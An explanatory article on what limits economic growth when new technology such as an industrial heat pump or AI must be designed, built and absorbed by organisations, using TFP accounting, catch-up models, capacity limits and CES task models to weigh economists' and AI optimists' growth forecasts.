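# What limits economic growth when new technology must be built into physical and organisational systems

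## How a new technology becomes economic growth

Economic growth is the increase over time in an economy's output, the goods and services it produces. Economists measure output as real gross domestic product (GDP), which values these goods and services at constant prices. Output per person is a rough measure of living standards. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) estimates that US growth has been roughly 2 percent a year for the past 150 years.

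Most economists trace long-run growth in output per person to new technology. But an invention raises output only after someone has worked out the details, factories have built it, and the people who use it have reorganised their work. Any of these steps can hold up the rest, and knowing which one does is more pressing now that AI can produce programs and technical plans much faster than people could.

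### Output, inputs and productivity

Output depends on the labour and capital that go into production and on how much producers get out of them. Labour means hours worked, with an adjustment for skill and experience. Capital means equipment and structures, and in official accounts also intellectual property such as software and the results of research. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to the combined quantity of the two. Its growth is what remains after subtracting the contributions of the inputs:

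growth of TFP = growth of output − (capital's weight × growth of capital) − (labour's weight × growth of labour)

US output in private business outside farming grew by 2.6 percent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026). Capital input grew by 2.7 percent, labour input by 1.1 percent and the two combined by 1.7 percent, which implies a weight of a little under 0.4 on capital. Capital therefore contributed about 1.0 percentage point to output growth and labour about 0.7. The Bureau puts growth in total factor productivity (TFP) at 0.8 percent, and the three contributions sum to 2.5 rather than 2.6 because of rounding. TFP grew by 1.0 percent a year over 2019–25, so a technology that raised annual TFP growth by one percentage point would double the recent pace.

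TFP measures technology imperfectly. It includes the effects of better management as well as better machines, along with errors in measuring everything else. Some of the effect of new technology is also counted as capital. In 2024, intellectual property contributed 1.6 of the 2.7 percentage points of growth in capital input, and equipment only 0.5.

### Levels and growth rates

A technology can raise the level of output without permanently raising its growth rate. If an invention makes the economy 10 percent more productive once everyone uses it, it adds just under one percentage point a year to growth if it spreads over ten years, and about a third of a point if it spreads over thirty. In both cases growth then falls back to its old rate, and output stays 10 percent higher than it would have been. A lasting rise in the growth rate requires a faster stream of improvements, each of which has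 to reach users. Explosive growth means that the growth rate itself keeps rising.

Growth rates are hard to judge by feel because they compound. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend first estimating how much richer the economy will be in 15 years, then working out the annual rate. If output multiplies by a factor F over 15 years, the annual rate is F^(1/15) − 1.

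| Annual growth | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.35 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |

Output needs to grow by an average of only 4.7 percent a year to double in 15 years, but by 16.6 percent a year to rise tenfold. If growth starts slowly, it must be faster later to reach the same level. If output grows by 2 percent a year for the first five years, it must then grow by 6.1 percent a year for the next ten to double on schedule.

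### From a better heat pump to higher output

A heat pump uses electricity to move heat from a cooler place to a warmer one, as a refrigerator does. In a factory, it can use waste heat to make hot water or steam, delivering several units of heat for each unit of electricity. Suppose engineers develop a new compressor and refrigerant cycle that provide the same heat with a third less electricity, and a dairy wants to replace its gas boiler with the new heat pump. The example is invented, but real projects show what has to happen next.

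Design work produces the instructions for something new before anyone builds or uses it. For the heat pump, these include calculations, drawings, control software and manufacturing instructions. The dairy also needs its own design, since every plant uses heat at different temperatures and hours. Ireland's energy authority, SEAI, recommends in its *Electrification of Industrial Heat Guide* (2025) that designers work from at least twelve months of data on where a site needs heat and where it wastes it. Planning alone can take years. For large heat pumps in German heating networks, Agora Energiewende gives 18 to 24 months for the initial assessment and preliminary planning, and about six more for design and approval.

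A finished design moves the frontier, which is the productivity the economy would have if the best existing designs were used everywhere, but it does not yet change output. The next step is physical integration, which means building, installing and connecting the equipment, structures and energy supply that the technology needs. A manufacturer has to tool up and build the pump. The dairy has to find floor space and fit heat exchangers, pipes and perhaps a storage tank, and it may need a bigger electricity connection. SEAI warns that extra grid capacity in Ireland can take 18 months to five years to arrive. Walmsley, Lincoln and colleagues find in *High temperature heat pumps guidance*, written for industry in New Zealand, that fitting a pump into its site commonly costs at least as much as the pump.

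*Heat Pump Project* (2023), a report by the Australian meat company Hardwick Processors, describes one such installation. The pump supplies about one megawatt of heat, and the company doubled the site's electrical supply capacity as part of the project. Days before the power upgrade, the network operator found that it needed an extra communications device to monitor and control the site's solar panels and battery. The panels and battery stood idle for about two and a half months. The first analysis was done more than three years before the report, and the plant's water use grew by 20 percent in that time, so the engineers had to match the pump to demand that was changing.

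Organisational integration means changing tasks, skills, management, rules and business relations so that people can use the technology well. SEAI calls the switch to electric heat a "significant business transformation project". The company at Hardwick described heat pumps in refrigeration systems like its own as "definitely not plug and play". Its staff review the heat pump daily and look for trends every week, and it was still writing its maintenance schedule when it reported. The work went fairly smoothly because the programmers had helped to develop the plant's existing controllers. The company thought an outside contractor would have needed much more time.

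Once the hypothetical dairy's heat pump runs well, the dairy makes the same milk powder with less energy. The workers and equipment that supplied the saved energy can produce something else, and TFP rises by a very small amount. Thousands of sites must do the same before the effect is visible in national output. The adoption lag, the time between an invention and its use, will differ among sites. It depends partly on capital turnover, the rate at which owners replace old equipment. Walmsley and colleagues report average lifetimes of around 20 years for industrial heat pumps, comparable to those of boilers, so a dairy with a nearly new boiler has little reason to replace it soon. The gain also depends on how intensively each site uses the technology, and a plant that installs the pump but still runs mostly on gas gains little.

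### Where the lines fall

Some work fits more than one of these headings. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international handbook on measuring research and development (R&D), offers a usable rule for the similar problem of deciding what counts as R&D. In its example, engineers build several prototypes of a pump for corrosive liquids, put them through accelerated life tests with different chemicals, and use any failures to improve the pump. Building and testing prototypes counts as R&D while the aim is still to improve the product, but making further copies after the tests succeed does not.

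Design work, by the same rule, includes prototypes, pilot plants built to gather engineering data, and clinical trials of a drug before approval. Preparing a factory for mass production is physical integration, even when it involves a lot of adjusting of a welding machine's settings. Safety approval, meaning permits, inspections and certificates, counts as organisational integration because it concerns the rules under which people may use a technology. Know-how that operators pick up on the job also counts as organisational integration, until somebody does the design work of turning it into a new procedure or a revised drawing that others can follow.

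Design work, as defined here, is broader than R&D in one respect. It includes routine design, such as the pipe drawings for a single dairy, while the OECD excludes routine design, such as the plans for a standard building, from R&D. The definition used here also counts some slow physical testing as design, so design as a whole can stay expensive even if drafting becomes very cheap.

### Binding constraints

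A binding constraint is a step or input that, if eased, would raise output or growth now. The idea comes from mathematical optimisation, and *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) applied it to economic policy in developing countries. The paper gives each obstacle a multiplier, which measures the direct gain from easing that obstacle slightly and is zero if the obstacle does not bind. A large obstacle may not be binding. For example, a country that taxes foreign borrowing heavily may gain almost nothing from lifting the tax if it has enough savings but too few worthwhile investments.

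The dairies show how two constraints can bind at the same time. Suppose 50 dairies want the new pump and the factory can build 30 a year. The network operator can add 20 megawatts of connections a year. Specialist teams, who retrain operators and rewrite production schedules, can supply 16 team-years of work. A standard installation takes 2 megawatts and one team-year. A dairy that stores hot water and moves its cleaning to quieter hours needs only 1 megawatt, but the reorganisation takes two team-years.

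The best plan uses all the available megawatts and team-years to complete eight standard installations and four reorganised ones, for a total of twelve dairies a year. Three more megawatts or three more team-years would raise the total to thirteen, so each extra unit of either adds a third of a dairy. A bigger pump factory would not raise the total. The power network therefore limits physical integration, and the supply of specialists limits organisational integration.

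These values change as conditions do. If the operator could add 32 megawatts, the teams could carry out sixteen standard installations, and further connections would have no value until there were more teams. A better design could also add dairies, even though nobody had been waiting for one. Cutting the standard installation's need from 2 megawatts to 1.5 would raise the total from twelve to fourteen, whereas a second design that performed no better than the first would add none. Hausmann and colleagues stress interactions of this sort, but say most are very hard to work out in advance. They advise looking for the constraints with the largest direct effects.

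### The dispute over AI

Many people who build AI expect abundant machine intelligence to speed growth greatly. Moll and Imas, who disagree, collect several of their forecasts. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of growth of 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in the essay *Situational Awareness*, wrote of 30 percent or more within the decade, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to allow for doublings of the economy in the 2030s. Machines and factories can multiply faster than people can, but adding more of them to a fixed workforce brings diminishing gains. If machines can do the work of people, labour stops being the limit and gains diminish more slowly or not at all. AI can also do research, including research on better AI and robots, so each round of progress may bring the next one sooner. Standard growth theory allows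 for all of this, as Moll and Imas acknowledge. On the optimists' view, machines will also increasingly take over slow steps such as construction and reorganisation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth at 30 percent or more by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation earlier than economists assume.

Many economists expect the slow steps that follow design to hold back most of the gain, at least for some time. They point to weak links, tasks that are all needed and substitute poorly for one another, so the scarcest ones limit total output. Jones observes that people now have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are nowhere near that much more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws on Jones's work and lists land, natural resources,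 and organisational and political change among the possible limits on growth. Estimates vary a good deal. According to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) suggests that output will be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion may be detectable some time after 2100. The same paper's fastest scenario has growth reaching 13 percent by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor. Moll and Imas consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that AI will speed up growth, but expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

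## Delays and capacity limits as two ways integration can slow growth

Slow integration can hold back growth by delaying improvements or by limiting how many of them people can put to use each year. With a delay, such as a dairy's three-year wait for a bigger electricity connection, output grows later but at the same rate, because improvements still reach users as often as designers produce them. A capacity limit restricts the growth rate itself. For example, if the network operator can add only 20 megawatts a year and customers ask for 40, the queue grows every year.

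The difference between a delay and a capacity limit matters most when design speeds up. If integration only delays improvements, growth eventually speeds up to match. But if integration can handle improvements only at a limited rate, designing them faster than that just adds to the queue of improvements waiting to be integrated.

### Steps in series

Suppose, for illustration, that a new kind of factory takes three years to design, four to build and five to reorganise around, and that each step must finish before the next begins. The factory reaches full use after 12 years. If AI makes design free and instant, reaching full use still takes nine years.

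Making design instant brings factories into full use three years sooner, but it does not permanently raise the number that get there each year. Suppose companies begin 100 factory projects a year, and each takes three years to design and another nine to reach full use. When design becomes instant, the 300 projects still being designed are all ready for construction at once. If builders and managers can handle them all, those 300 factories reach full use together nine years later, instead of over the three years after that, and the flow then returns to 100 a year. If builders and managers cannot handle so many at once, some projects have to wait.

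If every technology in an economy growing by 2 percent a year arrived three years sooner, output would eventually be about 6 percent higher but would still grow by 2 percent a year. Cheap design may also lead companies to start more projects each year. That would raise growth more than earlier arrival would, but only while builders and managers can take on the extra projects.

Steps often overlap in practice. If staff could start reorganising on the day construction began, the factory would take 3 + 5 = 8 years, and faster construction would not save any time.

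Medicine is a real example of steps in series. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems that match human accuracy at diagnosis in research settings often need three to five more years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training before they come into wide use. AI coding assistants, by comparison, spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release. These figures measure delays, but not how many new diagnostic systems hospitals could absorb in a year if dozens were ready at once.

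### A frontier that keeps moving

In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, Nelson and Phelps (1966) wanted to explain why better-educated American farmers adopted new methods sooner. They compared productivity in use, A, with frontier productivity, T.

Their simplest model is a fixed delay, A(t) = T(t − w), so productivity in use equals the frontier of w years ago. If the frontier grows at rate g, so does A, and A stays at a fraction e^(−gw) of T. With a nine-year delay, A is 84 percent of the frontier when g is 2 percent and 41 percent when g is 10 percent. The delay does not change long-run growth, but it costs more output the faster the frontier moves. Nelson and Phelps were not satisfied with this model, partly because the lag stays the same however profitable the waiting techniques become. They therefore proposed a catch-up equation:

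dA/dt = φ(T − A)

Here φ is the adoption rate, the share of the gap that the economy closes per year. A rises faster when the gap is wider.

Equipment replacement leads to the same equation. Suppose an economy has a fixed number of machines, which wear out at random at a rate φ, and owners always buy the best available replacement. In a short time dt, owners replace a fraction φ dt of the machines, whose average productivity is A, with machines of frontier productivity T. Average productivity therefore rises by φ(T − A)dt, so dA/dt = φ(T − A).

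To find where the economy settles, let x = A/T. Because T grows at rate g,

dx/dt = φ(1 − x) − gx = φ − (φ + g)x

and x stops changing at φ/(φ + g). The lag w is the number of years since the frontier stood where A stands now. The frontier grows by a factor of e^(gw) in that time, so e^(gw) = (φ + g)/φ and

w = ln(1 + g/φ)/g

Suppose φ is 5 percent a year, which fits machines that last 20 years on average. If the frontier grows by 2 percent a year, A settles at 71 percent of T, a lag of about 17 years. This assumes that machines wear out at random. If owners always replaced the oldest machines first, at the same rate, the lag would be about 10 years.

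Suppose AI raises the frontier's growth to 10 percent a year. Growth of the technology in use equals φ(T/A − 1), so it rises gradually as the gap between the frontier, T, and the technology in use, A, widens. With a fixed nine-year delay, by contrast, growth of the technology in use stays the same for nine years and then jumps. The rates in the table compound continuously.

| Years after the frontier speeds up | Growth in use, fixed nine-year delay | Growth in use, 5% catch-up | A as a share of T, 5% catch-up |
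|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 71% |
| 5 | 2% | 4.7% | 51% |
| 10 | 10% | 7.0% | 42% |
| 20 | 10% | 9.2% | 35% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.8% | 34% |

In the catch-up model, growth in the technology in use approaches 10 percent even though owners replace no more machines per year than before, because each new machine improves more on the one it replaces. A fixed adoption rate is therefore a kind of delay, although people in the first decade could easily mistake it for a limit on growth.

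When the frontier speeds up, the measured lag falls from 17 years to 11, even though φ is unchanged and productivity in use drops from 71 to 33 percent of the frontier. The lag shortens because recent machines account for more of average productivity when the frontier moves fast. A shorter lag therefore does not prove that people are adopting technology more readily.

Faster adoption speeds up growth only during a transition in this model, but the eventual gain in productivity can be large. Doubling φ to 10 percent would eventually raise productivity in use by about 17 percent if the frontier grew by 2 percent a year, and by 50 percent if it grew by 10 percent. Nelson and Phelps similarly concluded that education, which raises φ in their model, has a greater payoff when technology advances faster. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) uses a process of this general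 type for countries that import AI, with domestic effectiveness approaching a global frontier.

### A ceiling on growth

A true ceiling on growth requires a different assumption, such as a limit on how often a firm can reorganise and how much it gains each time. Suppose, again for illustration, that a firm can reorganise only once every five years and that each reorganisation raises its productivity by at most 20 percent. Its productivity then cannot grow faster than 1.2^(1/5) − 1, or about 3.7 percent a year, however many new designs arrive.

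If the frontier grows by 2 percent a year, it advances about 10 percent in five years, and the firm can absorb all of that in one reorganisation. At 10 percent a year, the frontier advances 61 percent in five years, but the firm can absorb only 20 percent in each reorganisation. After 20 years, the frontier is nearly seven times as high as at the start, while the firm's productivity has only doubled. To keep up, the firm would have to reorganise about every 23 months or gain 61 percent from each five-yearly reorganisation.

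A gain of 20 percent looks high compared with the measured effects of some reorganisations. *Productivity and Organization in Portuguese Firms* (Caliendo, Mion and colleagues, 2019) studied manufacturers that added or dropped layers of management. Firms usually added one layer at a time, which the paper explains with a model in which every firm needs a whole chief executive, so a small firm cannot adopt a fraction of a large firm's structure. It estimates that an extra layer raises the quantity a firm makes from given inputs by about 6 percent, though one maker of aluminium cookware gained 16.9 percent. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues) reports an experiment in India that gave free management consulting to randomly chosen textile plants, and found that the new practices raised productivity by 17 percent in the first year.

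A gain of 6 percent every five years would allow growth of 1.2 percent a year from this source, and a gain of 17 percent would allow 3.2 percent. Growth could exceed these rates. An extra layer of managers is a much narrower change than redesigning work around a major technology, and the Indian plants were adopting existing practices that they had mostly lacked information about. The five-year interval is also an assumption.

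A limit on each firm does not necessarily limit the whole economy, because new firms can start out with the latest methods and better-run firms can take customers from worse ones. In some places, though, these effects may be weak. Bloom and colleagues concluded that competition had not forced badly managed Indian firms to close because shortages of managerial time seemed to limit how much business moved between firms.

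### Can a firm skip generations of technology?

The ceiling of 3.7 percent comes from the limited size of each step together with the five-year wait. If the firm could jump straight to the frontier whenever it reorganised, the five-year cycle would only delay it. The firm would never be more than five years behind, and over the long run it would grow as fast as the frontier.

The catch-up equation depends on such jumps. If owners replace 5 percent of their machines a year and the frontier grows by 2 percent a year, a new machine is 1.4 times as productive as the average machine it replaces. If the frontier grows by 10 percent, the ratio eventually has to reach three. If a plant can get at most twice the old machine's productivity from the new one, perhaps because the rest of the plant cannot keep up, the average productivity of machines in use can never grow by more than 5 percent a year.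 More generally, the ceiling is φ(m − 1), where φ is the share of machines replaced each year and m is the largest ratio of new to old productivity that a replacement can achieve.

Skipping versions of a technology saves work, since a firm that passes over four versions of a machine does one installation instead of five. But it can destroy expertise. *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) models a user who gets better at a technology by using it and loses some of that skill on switching, losing more the bigger the leap. In the model, a user can become so good at an old technology that switching is never worthwhile, and productivity then stops growing in the long run. A less skilled user has less to lose, may keep switching, and can eventually overtake the more skilled one.

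*Technology Adoption, Learning-by-Doing, and Economic Growth* (Parente, 1994) models firms that choose which technology to adopt and when, and that build up expertise between adoptions. Under some assumptions, each firm's output grows unevenly while output per person in the whole economy grows at a constant rate. National growth can therefore be steady even when individual firms adopt new technology only occasionally.

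Both papers are theoretical, and neither establishes how large a leap a real firm can make. A firm also gains more from leaping when the frontier is far ahead. A manager who would not disrupt a working plant to raise its output by 20 percent might well do so to triple it.

How catch-up depends on distance decides whether growth has a ceiling, as Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, show. They compare the Nelson–Phelps equation with a "logistic" version, in which technologies far ahead of current practice are harder to adopt. Leaving out a country's own innovations, the two are:

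Nelson–Phelps: growth of A = φ(T/A − 1)

Logistic: growth of A = φ(1 − A/T)

As T pulls away from A, the Nelson–Phelps growth rate rises without limit, but the logistic rate can never exceed φ. If φ is again 5 percent and the frontier grows by 2 percent a year, A in the logistic version settles at 60 percent of T and also grows by 2 percent. If the frontier's growth then jumps to 10 percent, the growth rate of A is 2.9 percent after five years, 3.5 percent after ten and 4.2 percent after twenty. It approaches 5 percent, and A falls further behind T. Before the jump, A grows by 2 percent a year in both versions, so no one could tell from a long record of steady growth at that rate whether an economy had a ceiling.

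Benhabib and Spiegel tested the equations on TFP growth in 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, with the United States as the frontier. The logistic version fit the data better. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling per person in 1960 to match American TFP growth. Twenty-seven countries had less than that, and 22 of them fell further behind the United States over the next 35 years.

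This is some evidence that distance from the technological frontier can slow catch-up, but it comes from countries with very little schooling, which often had other obstacles to growth too. By 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below the estimated threshold. The results are little help in judging whether well-equipped firms in a rich country would reach a capacity limit if their own frontier suddenly accelerated.

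### Buying faster adoption

So far φ has been constant, but firms can spend money to adopt sooner. Comin and Gertler (2003), in *Medium Term Business Cycles*, built this choice into a model of booms and slumps. Researchers invent new products, and adopters buy the rights and try to make the products usable. Each year an adopter succeeds with probability λ and otherwise tries again. Ignoring the small share of products that go out of date, the number of products in use therefore rises each year by λ times the number still waiting, which is the catch-up equation with λ in place of φ.

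Spending more raises λ, with diminishing returns, and adopters spend until another dollar brings only a dollar's worth of expected gain. A usable product is worth more in a boom, so adoption speeds up then and slows in a slump. Comin and Gertler set λ at 10 percent a year in normal times, an average wait of ten years, and assumed that 10 percent more spending raises it by about 9 percent, which would shorten the wait to a little over nine years. They admit that their estimate of the effect of spending is crude. It comes from a simple regression of the fall in capital-goods prices on manufacturers' development costs that doesn't account for other causes of cheaper equipment.

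Later work supports the idea that adoption responds to economic conditions. In *Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence*, Anzoategui, Comin and colleagues (2019) used a model with costly research and adoption. They concluded that a significant part of the fall in productivity after the Great Recession arose within the economy, and that weak demand played an important role.

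If AI produced many valuable designs, firms would have good reason to spend more on adopting them, which would raise φ and shorten the delays in the table above. But this spending would use output that people could otherwise consume or invest. In Comin and Gertler's model, every waiting product needs its own adoption effort, so if the backlog grew fivefold relative to the products in use, keeping λ steady would cost about five times as much relative to the economy's capital. The cost of replacing machines doesn't rise in this way, because owners install the same number each year however good the new ones are. The cost of adoption therefore depends largely on whether the work grows with the number of new designs or only with the number of machines and workplaces that need changing.

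### When a delay becomes a ceiling

Some kinds of capacity take time to build whatever the budget. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, studies this problem for workers who lose their jobs to AI and need retraining, which takes instructors, training places and time. If U people are in the queue, the number who finish retraining and find work each year is

M = Z(1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

where Z is the most that the system can handle in a year and ρ is the completion rate when it is not crowded. Levy Yeyati sets ρ at 1.26 a year, based on American training records, so an uncrowded worker takes about nine and a half months on average. In the main scenario Z is about 2.6 percent of the workforce a year.

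With 1 percent of the workforce in the queue for training, about 1 percent completes it each year, and the average wait is roughly a year. With 5 percent in the queue, 2.4 percent completes it each year. Doubling the queue to 10 percent raises that only to 2.6 percent, and the average wait approaches four years. (These waits exclude people who give up.) The training system therefore acts as a Nelson–Phelps delay while the queue is short, with completions roughly proportional to the number waiting, but as a capacity limit once the queue is long. Waiting times from a period of slow change would be a poor guide to what happens when change speeds up.

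Levy Yeyati compares two paths to AI automating 35 percent of labour tasks. Going from 10 to 90 percent of eventual adoption takes 14.6 years on the slower path and 4.4 years on the faster one. The share of displaced workers who permanently leave the labour force is 8 percent on the slower path and 26 percent on the faster one. Faster adoption also brings productivity gains sooner, but it raises market output on balance only if the remaining gain at full adoption is at least 12 percent. This threshold falls to 7.2 percent if the calculation includes the value of free time to people who stop working.

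The exact figures depend heavily on the scenario. Levy Yeyati assumes the level of training capacity instead of estimating it. If AI eventually automates only 25 percent of tasks, the break-even gain falls from 7.2 to 3.8 percent. Doubling training capacity from the outset lowers the 7.2 percent figure to 3.4 percent, but letting capacity grow by 5 percent a year lowers it only to 6.5 percent, because capacity would expand by less than a quarter during the 4.4 years of the faster transition.

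## Weak links and why very cheap design may raise output little

Even if every new design reached its users at once, cheap design might raise output only a little, because production needs many things besides designs. Jones gives the example of the iPhone, which Apple has to design, manufacture, market, sell and support. A failure at any of these steps can destroy much of the product's value. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of development on the same idea in 1993. He was partly inspired by the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after cold weather made its rubber O-ring seals brittle, a fault that the quality of its other parts could not make up for.

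### The task model

In the task model, an economy produces output Y by combining many tasks:

Y = [α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y₁ is the amount of the first task that people or machines complete, α₁ is that task's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. If σ is 0.3 and design becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to other tasks, firms use only about 3 percent more of it relative to the others, so the share of their budgets they spend on design falls. Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function because σ stays the same whatever the mix of tasks.

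The arithmetic is easiest when σ is 0.5, because the exponent (σ−1)/σ is then −1:

Y = 1/(α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂ + …)

Suppose design has a weight of 0.1, everything else has a weight of 0.9, and both amounts start at 1, so output is also 1. If the amount of design grows without limit and everything else stays at 1, the term 0.1/Y₁ shrinks towards zero and output rises towards 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If design instead falls towards zero, the same term grows without limit and output falls towards zero.

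The same thing happens for every σ below 1, because the exponent is negative. Output falls to zero if any one task is missing, and an unlimited amount of one task still leaves output finite. If σ is above 1, the exponent is positive, so output can continue without a task, and unlimited design alone would make output unlimited. If σ is exactly 1, output needs some of every task, but enough of one can make up for any shortage of another.

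When σ is low, the gains from more design run out quickly. If σ is 0.3 and design accounts for 10 percent of costs, doubling the amount of design raises output by 3.6 percent. Ten times as much design raises output by 4.6 percent, and an infinite amount gives the same figure to one decimal place. Halving the amount of design cuts output by about 14 percent. An AI system that doubled the amount of design would therefore bring most of the available gain, and a far better one would add very little unless the other tasks improved too.

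### How much free design would add

The largest possible gain depends only on σ and on the share of costs that goes to design. Write D for the part of the sum that comes from design and E for the part that comes from everything else. Before the change,

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = D + E

In a competitive market each task earns what it adds to output, so D/(D + E) equals design's share of costs, s. If design becomes infinitely productive, D vanishes and the new output Y′ satisfies

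Y′^((σ−1)/σ) = E

Dividing the second equation by the first gives (Y′/Y)^((σ−1)/σ) = 1 − s, and therefore

Y′/Y = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this formula to software, which they put at about 2 percent of GDP, and to cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. They roughly estimate cognitive work at half of all labour income, or about a third of GDP, since labour receives around two-thirds of GDP. The 10 percent share for design in the table is hypothetical, since official R&D figures leave out routine design.

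| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 0.9% | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| Design (10%, hypothetical) | 5% | 11% | 37% |
| Half of all labour income (33%) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti report an 18 percent gain for half of labour income at σ = 0.3, but their formula gives 19 percent. All the gains in the table are one-time increases in the level of output.

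The estimated gain depends heavily on σ. Taylor, who edits the journal that published Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, reports one of its illustrative results: GDP would rise by 19 percent if AI replaced all cognitive labour and that labour made up half of the economy's inputs. This result fits a σ of 0.2. Under the same assumptions, output would rise by 35 percent if σ were 0.3 and double if σ were 0.5. For free design to double output from a 10 percent cost share, σ would have to be about 0.87.

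### Evidence that σ is low

Jones and Tonetti mostly rely on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. They cite an average estimate of 0.3 from a review by Gechert and colleagues, 0.4 to 0.5 from Young, and 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval. They treat these figures as upper limits on σ because firms can respond to higher wages by automating whole tasks as well as by changing the mix of tasks, which makes it easier to replace labour with capital than to replace one task with another.

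Spending on computers also points to a low σ. Computing power has grown enormously, but computers' share of US business income rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other tasks, its share should have kept rising as it got cheaper. The rise in the 1990s is consistent with a low σ, because in the task model the share also grows when computers take over new tasks.

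The evidence still leaves a wide range for the elasticity of substitution. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5, a common choice in this literature, in their January 2026 draft and 0.3 in version 0.4, from March. A version that Bayesian Investor discussed in July used 0.2. Across these versions, the output gain from free cognitive labour, as calculated by the formula, falls from 50 percent to 19 percent and then to 11 percent.

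### Where the freed workers go

The formula holds the amount of every other task fixed, which amounts to assuming that designers do nothing useful after AI takes over their work. Suppose instead that they and their equipment move to the remaining tasks and are as productive there as the people and equipment already doing them. The remaining tasks then expand by a factor of 1/(1−s), which raises the total gain to

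Y′/Y = (1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ))

For a 10 percent design share, the gains become 16, 23 and 52 percent instead of 5, 11 and 37. When σ is low, most of the benefit of free design comes from having more people to do other work.

The difference is also large for cognitive work. If AI did half of all paid work and everyone it replaced moved to the other half, the number of people doing the remaining human tasks would double. With σ at 0.3 and the same stock of equipment, output would rise by about 48 percent instead of 19 percent. These figures are optimistic because retraining takes time, for example when a software designer becomes an electrician. The limited training capacity in Levy Yeyati's model could delay much of this extra gain for years.

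A model in which displaced workers search for jobs in other occupations can produce very fast growth. In the extreme scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15 percent a year. Anthropic's institute published the paper. Jones took leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic from June 30, 2026, according to an author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of the essay.

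### Baumol's cost disease

The idea that growth depends on the slowest essential activities goes back to the economist William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that sectors with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of GDP. As farming and manufacturing have become far more productive, their products have become cheaper, and a growing share of spending has gone to services whose productivity grows slowly. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

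The task model shows how the disease slows growth. Suppose productivity grows by 10 percent a year in design and 1 percent in the other tasks, σ is 0.3, and workers move freely between tasks. Overall productivity growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by cost shares. If design starts at 10 percent of costs, overall productivity initially grows by 1.9 percent a year. After 20 years, design's share of costs has fallen to about 3 percent and overall growth to 1.3 percent, even though design productivity still grows by 10 percent a year.

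*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, combines Baumol's observation with Joseph Zeira's 1998 model of automation. In Zeira's model σ is 1, and machines do a share α of the work. If general productivity grows at rate g, long-run growth in output per person is g/(1−α), which is higher than g because some of the extra output is invested in more machines. If g is 1 percent, growth is 1.5 percent when machines do a third of the work, and 10 percent when they do nine-tenths. The model therefore implies that growth and capital's share of income should have risen steadily over two centuries of automation, but both stayed fairly stable for most of the twentieth century.

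This stability is easier to explain when σ is below 1. Capital's share of income then rises when machines take over a new task and falls as the machines doing old tasks become cheap. Aghion and colleagues give conditions under which these two effects balance, so that growth is steady and capital's share stays well below 100 percent even when machines do nearly everything. In the same way, research tasks that remain hard to improve can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research.

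### How much past growth came from automation

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* puts numbers on this idea. Jones and Tonetti assume that either people or machines can do each task, and that firms choose whichever is cheaper. A firm switches to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. Growth in TFP is therefore

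growth of TFP = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else that raises TFP, such as better products. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people, in percentage points a year.

Jones and Tonetti derive the baseline from the growth of labour productivity, adjusted for labour's share of income, which was 2.3 percent a year in US private business between 1950 and 2023. Some of this growth happened because machines took over tasks and left people to concentrate on fewer. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, this effect adds at least x/(1−σ) to annual growth. With x at 1.7 percent and σ at 0.3, that is about 2.4 percent a year, so the baseline is at most −0.1 percent. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital's share averaged 0.35, so the machines'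 lead must have been at least 3.6 points.

This calculation assumes that firms tend to automate tasks with above-average labour costs. Jones and Tonetti justify this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines are often good at tasks people find hard, such as complex calculation, and bad at tasks people find easy, such as walking.

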